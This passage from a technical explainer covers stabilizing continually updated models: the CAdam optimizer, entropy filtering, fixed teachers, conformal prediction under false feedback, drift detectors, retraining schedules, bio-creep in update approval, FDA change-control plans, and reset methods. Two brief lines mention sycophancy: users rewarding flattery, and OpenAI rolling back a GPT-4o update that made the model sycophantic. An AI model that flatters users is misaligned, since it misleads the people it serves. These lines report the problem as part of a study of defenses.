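Suppose a parameter's gradient has been +1 for a long time and switches to −1. If Adam keeps 90% of its average gradient at each step, the average changes sign on the seventh step. Over the first six steps, Adam moves the parameter further in the old direction, by about 2.4 full steps in total, while CAdam leaves it unchanged.

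The check lets a lot of noise through. Because m already includes g, they have the same sign about 64% of the time even if the gradients are pure, normally distributed noise. A single opposing gradient more than nine times as large as the old average also passes, because it reverses the average's sign.

The researchers tested CAdam with five kinds of model on Criteo, a public dataset of ad clicks. They scored each model by AUC, which measures how well it ranks clicked ads above the rest.

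| Optimizer | Average AUC, original data | Average AUC, 1% of non-clicks relabelled as clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80.92% | 80.53% |
| CAdam | 80.94% | 80.82% |

CAdam made almost no difference on the original data but avoided about two-thirds of the damage from false clicks. In seven 48-hour tests on live recommendation systems, it raised a version of AUC by 0.10 to 0.49 percentage points, averaging 0.30. Gains in all seven tests are unlikely to be chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.1 points is worth about $15 million a year in a system with over 30 million active users. CAdam has run in 16 live settings for more than nine months.

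CAdam does not always outperform other optimizers. With 40% label noise on the CIFAR-10 images, the Lion optimizer reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for CAdam and 76.0% for Adam. On GPT-2, a small language model, CAdam's best results were about the same as Adam's.

CAdam also doesn't protect against consistent bias. If users reward flattery day after day, the new gradients agree with the average and CAdam lets every update through.

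### Skipping unreliable samples

A model that adapts without labels can skip whole samples. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked a network's gradients as entropy minimization made it collapse. The gradients' length first rose sharply and then fell almost to zero, by which time the network was giving every image the same label. On milder corruptions, where the network did not collapse, the length stayed in a stable range. This suggests that a few samples with very large gradients contribute heavily to the collapse.

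Clipping or discarding large gradients directly would require a threshold on gradient length, which is hard to set because typical lengths differ between networks and between types of corruption. A threshold on entropy is easier to set because entropy always lies between 0 and ln C, where C is the number of classes (for 1,000 classes, the maximum is 6.9). The researchers' method, SAR, therefore updates on a sample only if its entropy is below a fixed threshold, which removes many of the samples with large gradients.

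Some low-entropy samples still have large gradients. To make the network less sensitive to them, SAR first shifts the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest:

shifted θ = θ + ρ × g/‖g‖

SAR then calculates the gradient at the altered parameters and applies it to the original ones. This steers the network towards flat regions, where a bad step changes the entropy less, but it requires a second gradient calculation. As a last resort, SAR restores the original parameters if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low. It did this only three times in the experiments.

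When conditions change, the high-uncertainty samples that the filter removes may be the most useful ones for adapting the network. The filter also can't remove confident mistakes caused by a shortcut feature, like those on the Waterbirds images.

### Fixed and moving teachers

Another way to stabilize adaptation without labels is to use two copies of the network. The student learns from each batch, and the teacher provides the predictions or features that the student learns to match. In most such methods the teacher slowly follows the student:

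new teacher = β × old teacher + (1−β) × student

At the usual setting of β = 0.999, each batch moves the teacher's parameters only a thousandth of the way toward the student's. The weight of the original parameters in the teacher still halves every 693 batches. After 10,000 batches it is less than 0.01%, and the teacher is almost entirely an average of past versions of the student, including their mistakes. These mistakes make the teacher's guidance worse, which causes the student to make more mistakes.

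*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with a teacher whose parameters never change, although it still recalculates its normalization for each batch. The experiments used two simple training objectives and no other safeguards. The table shows the student's accuracy on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, and on CCC, the long benchmark described earlier.

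| Objective | Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen network) | None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Match the teacher's predictions | Moving | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Match the teacher's predictions | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Match features of the same image | Moving | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Match features of the same image | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

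After one pass through ImageNet-C, the fixed teacher and the updated teacher performed almost equally well, so the usual short test would not have revealed the problem. Updating the teacher more slowly only delayed the problem. With β = 0.9999, CoTTA did better than with a fixed teacher over 20 passes, but considerably worse over 100.

A fixed teacher also makes mistakes, but they don't compound because the teacher doesn't change. Students usually became more accurate than their fixed teachers, which Sójka and colleagues attribute to the extra information in matching differently altered versions of the same image.

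Four published methods that use a moving teacher were also tested with the teacher fixed, on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. The methods ended clearly below the frozen network in 21 of the 40 cases with moving teachers and in three of the 40 with fixed teachers.

In some cases, fixing the teacher removed a lot of useful adaptation. With batches of 64 images, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%, and on a set of drawings and other renditions from 50.5% to 39.5%. The fixed-teacher version was still more accurate than the frozen network, which scored 18.0% and 36.2%. The version with a moving teacher was better for as long as these tests lasted, but it misclassified more and more of the images that the original network had classified correctly.

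The update rate still matters with a fixed teacher. Raising CoTTA's learning rate tenfold on the same 20 passes reduced accuracy to 4.1% with a moving teacher and to 25.7% with a fixed one. Another method, RoTTA, fell to 4.1% even with a fixed teacher.

Periodic resets can work better than a fixed teacher. On CCC with batches of 64, RDumb, which returns to the original parameters at intervals, scored 37.0%, while the best of the four methods with a fixed teacher scored 26.3%. SAR scored 22.3%, but the network used batch normalization, which Niu and colleagues advise against.

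### A guarantee when some feedback is false

None of these rules can detect feedback that is consistently wrong. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone show in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) that a model can correct for false feedback in one narrow task, provided the correct feedback is sometimes available.

In conformal prediction, a model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For images, each label's score is 1 minus the model's probability for it, and the set contains every label whose score is no higher than a threshold r. After each image, the model adjusts the threshold:

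new r = r + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 otherwise, and α is the target miss rate. With α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the changes cancel out when one set in ten misses the label.

The proof that this works is short. If r rises above the highest possible score, B, the set contains every label, so the next result must be a hit and r falls. If r drops below zero, the set is empty, so the next result must be a miss and r rises. The threshold therefore stays within a band of width B + η. Since its total movement is η times the sum of all the (e − α) terms, after T images the miss rate can differ from α by at most

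(B + η)/(ηT)

This holds for any sequence of images, however the data drift. With B = 1, η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the difference is at most 0.2 percentage points. A higher update rate tightens this guarantee but makes the size of the sets fluctuate more.

The proof fails when some reports are false. Suppose a random fraction p of the reports are wrong, so that hits are reported as misses and misses as hits. The threshold then settles where the reported miss rate is α, which makes the true miss rate (α − p)/(1 − 2p). With α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the true rate is 5.6% instead of 10%. With p = 0.2, no threshold is high enough to bring the reported miss rate down to 10%, because 20% of the reports are false misses even when every set contains every label. As a result, r keeps rising by an average of 0.1η per image, and a lower update rate only slows the rise.

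The first remedy corrects reports that cannot be true. When r is above B, a reported miss must be false, so the model treats it as a hit. When r is below zero, the model treats every report as a miss. This keeps the threshold bounded, but the sets remain too large because false reports still have their full effect when r is between zero and B.

The second remedy also estimates p. In a number of test rounds, the model deliberately gives either the full set of labels or an empty one, so it knows what an honest report would be and can count the false ones. From then on, it replaces each report ē with

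(ē − p)/(1 − 2p)

At p = 0.2, a reported miss counts as 1.33 and a reported hit as −0.33. These values average to the true miss rate. If the false reports are random and independent, the difference from the target shrinks to zero as the number of images and test rounds grows.

In an experiment with 10,000 images from 100 classes, ordinary updating produced sets that included nearly all 100 labels. The first remedy made the sets much smaller, but they still included the right label more often than the 90% target. The second remedy stayed close to the target after only 50 test rounds.

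In those rounds the set is full or empty, which is useless to anyone who needs an answer. The correction also makes the threshold noisier as p increases, and at p = 0.5 the reports contain no information.

False reports can also come in long runs, for example from a faulty sensor. The researchers simulated this in a second experiment, predicting how highly people would rate photographs. Half of the reports were false overall, but the model could check at intervals whether reports were currently true or false and assume that nothing changed until the next check. Frequent checks kept coverage close to the target but wasted more rounds, while infrequent checks left the model using outdated results. The best interval was longer when the runs were longer.

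## Rules for accepting, scheduling and undoing updates

Clipping, dead zones and fixed teachers all act while the parameters are changing. Developers can also control updates from outside the model by choosing when to retrain, testing each new version before releasing it, and restoring an old version when a new one goes wrong.

### Drift detectors and false alarms

A drift detector is a statistical test that repeatedly checks incoming data for signs of change. Its false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when only chance has made the data look different. Its detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but lengthens the delay.

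Suppose a spam filter assumes that 10% of incoming messages are spam, and a detector checks this share in each batch of 900. Chance alone makes the share vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table shows the average waiting times, in batches, assuming this variation follows a normal distribution.

| When the alarm sounds | Between false alarms | To detect a rise to 11% | To detect a rise to 13% |
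|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 12% | 44 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Share above 12.5% | 161 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Share above 13% | 741 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Share above 12% twice in a row | 1,976 | 46 | 2.6 |

Waiting for a second high batch cuts false alarms far more than raising the threshold to 13%, and the delays are only slightly longer. But no rule in the table catches the small rise quickly without frequent false alarms.

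A false alarm does harm when it triggers an update. Suppose the filter responds to every alarm by replacing its estimate with the spam share in the latest batch. Under the first rule, the batches that cause false alarms have an average spam share of 12.4%, so the new estimate is on average 2.4 points too high. Because only an extreme batch can set off the alarm, the estimate's mean squared error is nearly six times what it would be if the filter restarted from a randomly chosen batch.

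After a real rise to 13%, the same response works well because the estimate is roughly right within a batch or two. A running estimate with η = 0.1 would need 22 batches to close 90% of the gap. Retraining only on batches that arrive after the alarm keeps most of this speed. It also avoids the extreme batches that cause false alarms, since the batches after a false alarm are ordinary.

### How often to retrain

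*How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* (Sima, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Purdue University, calculates how rarely a developer can retrain a model without losing much accuracy. It measures the model's total loss over T examples, each of which the model must predict before learning from it.

The first result assumes only that more training data never make the model worse on average. If the developer retrains after 1, 2, 4, 8 examples and so on, the total expected loss is at most twice what it would be with retraining after every example. The proof compares neighboring stretches of data. On examples 513 to 1,024, the developer uses a model trained on the first 512. A model retrained after every example had at least as high an expected loss on each of examples 257 to 512, because it had seen fewer than 512 examples. The later stretch is twice as long, so its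 total expected loss is at most twice as high. Over a million examples, this schedule needs only 20 retrainings.

Even fewer retrainings are enough if the loss falls slowly, in proportion to 1/t^α with α below 1. For α = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the recommended schedule has three retrainings, after about 136, 1,585 and 5,412 examples. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, this schedule led to three to four times as many mistakes as taking a training step after every example. A constant factor like this is acceptable in the theory, but many users would not accept it. Part of the gap may come from too little training, since the three retrainings involved only about 60 gradient steps in total, compared with 10,000 when training after every example.

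These results assume error-free labels, so they measure what a model loses when retraining is delayed but can't show that the delay protects it from noise. If each version learns from all the data so far, the frequency of retraining may have little effect on how much noise harms the model. Adam and colleagues found no significant effect of frequency in their hospital simulation when models kept all earlier records.

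Drift changes the retraining schedule. If the probability of any event changes by at most γ from one example to the next, Sima and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, about Tγ^(1/3) retrainings over T examples are enough to match the best known guarantee for retraining after every example. Retraining on this schedule continues at a steady pace, and its frequency doubles when drift is eight times as fast. They state the result for an unknown γ, but the proof uses γ to set the schedule, so a developer would need at least a rough estimate of it.

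The algorithm handles abrupt changes with a drift detector, which raises an alarm when the loss since the last retraining is higher than chance would explain. The algorithm then drops the data from before the alarm and collects new examples before retraining. A change too small to set off the alarm adds little loss before the next scheduled retraining.

Choosing a good retraining schedule requires some prior knowledge. Sima and colleagues also prove that if a developer can retrain only twice and doesn't know which of two families of models is in use, any rule based on observed losses does far worse than the best schedule for at least one family.

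### A hundred tries at a 5% test

Each retraining produces a candidate that may be no better than the current version. If every such candidate has a 5% chance of passing the test anyway, 100 of them will produce five approvals on average, and the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A team that produces a candidate every five hours, the shortest interval reported for Cursor's coding model, reaches 100 candidates in about three weeks.

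Lowering the pass rate for useless candidates from 5% to 0.05% reduces the chance of any false approval in 100 tries to about 5%. The stricter test also rejects more good candidates. An improvement that would pass the original test 80% of the time passes the stricter one only 21% of the time. Raising that back to 80% takes about 2.8 times as much test data.

Many approval tests also allow a small loss, because requiring a proven gain on every measure would block updates that improve one thing and leave the rest unchanged. If each update may be one point worse than the last, ten updates can lose ten points in total, even if every test result is correct.

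### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in medical software, where companies can produce new versions much faster than drug makers can produce new drugs.

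They simulated a diagnostic model and measured its sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A candidate update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six approval policies, running each simulation 50 times.

In the first simulation below, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. In the second, candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset.

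| Policy | Slowly worsening candidates: final specificity | Rising and falling candidates: final specificity | Growing dataset: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.2% | 92.2% |
| Test against the original version | 77.8% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 78.1% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
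| The same, with extra budget after a proven improvement | 78.2% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Testing only against the latest version allowed bio-creep and lowered specificity by almost seven points in the first simulation. Testing only against the original prevented that but failed in the second simulation, because a model that had improved a lot could get much worse and still beat the original. The two policies with error budgets avoided both problems, but they were slower to approve good candidates, which lowered average sensitivity in the third simulation by about ten points compared with approving everything. By the end of that simulation, all the policies that allowed updates had reached almost the same accuracy.

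The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new candidate uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the candidate's test has left the window. If the budget is spread evenly, it allows an error rate of roughly 1% per candidate.

Comparing a candidate with many old versions doesn't require a further correction. The policy tests it against them from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Suppose the candidate is acceptable compared with the first two versions but not the third. It can be approved only if it passes the third test by mistake, which has a chance of at most 1%, however many other tests there are.

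With an unlimited window, the policy would never get any budget back and would eventually stop approving updates. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle updates in between.

Drift is a bigger problem. In another simulation, the models' accuracy rose and fell in cycles, and each candidate was worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. The error-budget policy approved some candidates when they were performing well, and its average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier controls work only if the data distribution stays constant, and studies approval policies for when it shifts.

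### Reusing the same test data

Feng and colleagues test each candidate update only on data collected after the company proposed it. New test data can be expensive, so developers often reuse a holdout set, which is labelled data kept out of training, but they risk gradually fitting their models to it.

Suppose a holdout set has 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and a developer submits 100 classifiers that guess at random. The best is likely to score about 54%. If the developer reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote, the combination scores about 60% on the holdout set but is still only 50% accurate on new messages. This happens even though the developer never sees a label, because the scores contain information about the holdout labels.

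One defense is to report a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat that best score. With a margin of five points and a starting score of 50%, the chance that any of the 100 random classifiers passes is about 8%, so the developer usually learns almost nothing about the labels. But real improvements smaller than the margin also go unreported. Another defense is to add random noise to the reported scores, which makes small accidental differences harder to exploit.

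Feng and colleagues note that methods developed for machine-learning competitions can't evaluate a model that needs an input the old test set lacks. A fixed holdout set also goes out of date as conditions change, even if it stays completely secret.

### The US rule for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get permission for updates in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device. FDA explained in a webinar that changes consistent with the plan then need no further application.

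The current guidance for devices with AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency lists as final. FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. The recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

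The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), addresses several of the problems above. It recommends that manufacturers:

- compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version
- keep test data away from the people developing the model, and explain how they will prevent bias if they use the same test data repeatedly
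- state what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, observed drift or a fixed date
- record any change that fails its test for reasons they can't resolve, and not release it.

Comparing each update with both the original and the previous version is better than comparing it with either alone, but it still allows bio-creep. Suppose a device improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, and each later update is allowed to be up to one point less accurate than the one before. Ten updates could bring it back to 80%, and each would pass both comparisons. Testing each update against the best version so far would prevent this.

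The 2024 version accepts that some devices may update themselves, even continuously, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates and discuss them with FDA beforehand. One of its hypothetical examples is a patient monitor whose maker wants fewer false alarms. The maker may release a retrained model under the plan if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. If the new model can also predict a crisis, the plan does not cover advertising that ability.

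These tests depend on the quality of the data collected after release. If doctors have acted on the model's alerts, the records may make the model look more or less accurate than it is. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on regulating devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are in use.

### Going back to an earlier version

Some harmful updates will pass any test, so developers also need a way to undo them. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks whether a manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to a previous version. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model sycophantic.

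Restoring old parameters doesn't remove the data that the bad version produced. If a hospital goes back to last year's model but keeps the false labels that this year's model produced, the next retraining can bring back the same errors.

Models that adapt without labels are harder to manage because nobody can measure their accuracy as they run. RDumb resets the model to its original parameters every 1,000 updates, whether or not the model has deteriorated.

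A simple example shows what determines a good interval. Suppose a model has one parameter whose right value is now a distance M from where it started, and another that the data say nothing about, so noise moves it at random. If a reset returns both to their starting values every R updates, their average squared errors add up to about

M²/(2ηR) + Rη²σ²/2

The first term comes from relearning after each reset, and the second from the parameter drift that builds up between resets. Their total is smallest at R = M/(ση^(3/2)), where the two terms are equal. With M = σ = 1 and η = 0.01, this interval is 1,000 updates. Halving or doubling it raises the total by only about 25%, but resetting every 125 updates nearly quadruples the total. Press and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tuned RDumb, whose accuracy dropped noticeably only at very short intervals.

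### Resets triggered by unusual predictions

Mishra (January 2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces the fixed schedule with a drift detector. One version tracks the entropy of the model's predictions, H, along with its running average m and standard deviation s. It resets the model when

|H − m|/s > k

Another version applies the same rule to the KL divergence between current predictions and a reference. Each version can use either a full reset, which restores all the original parameters and the optimizer's state, or a soft reset, which moves the parameters part of the way back.

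Mishra tested all four on the medium level of CCC, the long benchmark of changing image corruptions, with a million images per run. The table shows average accuracy at three speeds of change.

| Method | Fast | Medium | Slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb, fixed schedule | 37.4% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| Entropy trigger, full reset | 43.1% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| KL trigger, full reset | 42.7% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
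| Entropy trigger, soft reset | 40.2% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| KL trigger, soft reset | 43.4% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 41.7% |

The best version improved average accuracy by 2.6 points. The gain was 5.7 points when corruptions changed fastest and half a point when they changed slowest. Soft resets were no better than the fixed schedule on average, but they scored 44.3% in a separate tuning test, so their value is unclear.

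The threshold k trades off false alarms against delay. Accuracy was 43.5% at k = 2, 44.2% at 2.5 and 42.8% at 3. If the entropy scores were independent and normally distributed, k = 2.5 would cause a false alarm about once in 81 checks. Mishra doesn't report the number of resets, so better timing may not explain the whole gain.

The entropy trigger also responds to changes in the images, so a switch from fog to snow can set it off while the model is working well. It might not detect a slow collapse, because the running average would follow the falling entropy.

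### Partial resets

Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which Lim and colleagues introduced in March 2026, uses a more specific sign of collapse. For each batch, it averages the network's raw class scores, converts the average to probabilities and measures how concentrated they are on a few classes. It triggers a reset when this concentration rises above its running average. After each reset, the running average starts at a high value, which gives the network time to adapt before another reset can occur.

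ASR resets only some layers, starting with those nearest the output, where earlier research suggests that damage from wrong labels begins. It resets more layers when the concentration is further above its average. During later training, it also pulls the parameters that mattered most on earlier images back towards their accumulated values, to recover some of what the reset erased.

The table compares ASR with fixed resets on CCC, using two adaptation methods.

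| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA alone | 43.24% | 19.03% | 0.32% |
| ETA with fixed resets | 49.47% | 39.42% | 9.77% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.20% | 41.88% | 17.10% |
| ROID alone | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

The rise from 15.41% to 22.21% on CCC-Hard seems to come from both better timing and restoring only some of the layers. In a smaller test, full ASR scored 21.4%. Replacing its trigger with a reset every 20,000 updates lowered the score to 17.2%, and restoring all the layers each time lowered it to 16.0%.

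ASR's advantage also depends on the network. It was much smaller with a Vision Transformer, where ROID scored 25.7% on CCC-Hard with fixed resets and 28.1% with ASR. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings using a small part of CCC-Hard, which may favor ASR on that benchmark, but they used the same settings on every other benchmark.

Resetting a model at fixed intervals can hurt performance when changes come at irregular times. Lim and colleagues randomly varied the length of each corruption in one CCC-Hard sequence. ROID scored 16.5% alone, 16.0% with fixed resets and 21.6% with ASR.

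A reset also discards what the model learned correctly, and this loss is clearest when old conditions return. Over 20 cycles through the same four corruptions, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first cycle to 38.0% on the last. With fixed resets it barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.8%, because the network kept losing what it had learned. With ASR it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

A false alarm is less dangerous here than in retraining, because it returns the model to parameters that developers have already tested. In one experiment, Lim and colleagues found that a lower threshold improved accuracy even though it caused more false alarms. They argue that a batch with unusually concentrated predictions would have produced a bad update anyway.

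ASR can miss errors that leave the predictions varied. A bird classifier that relies increasingly on the background may still predict a normal mix of waterbirds and landbirds, so ASR would not reset it.
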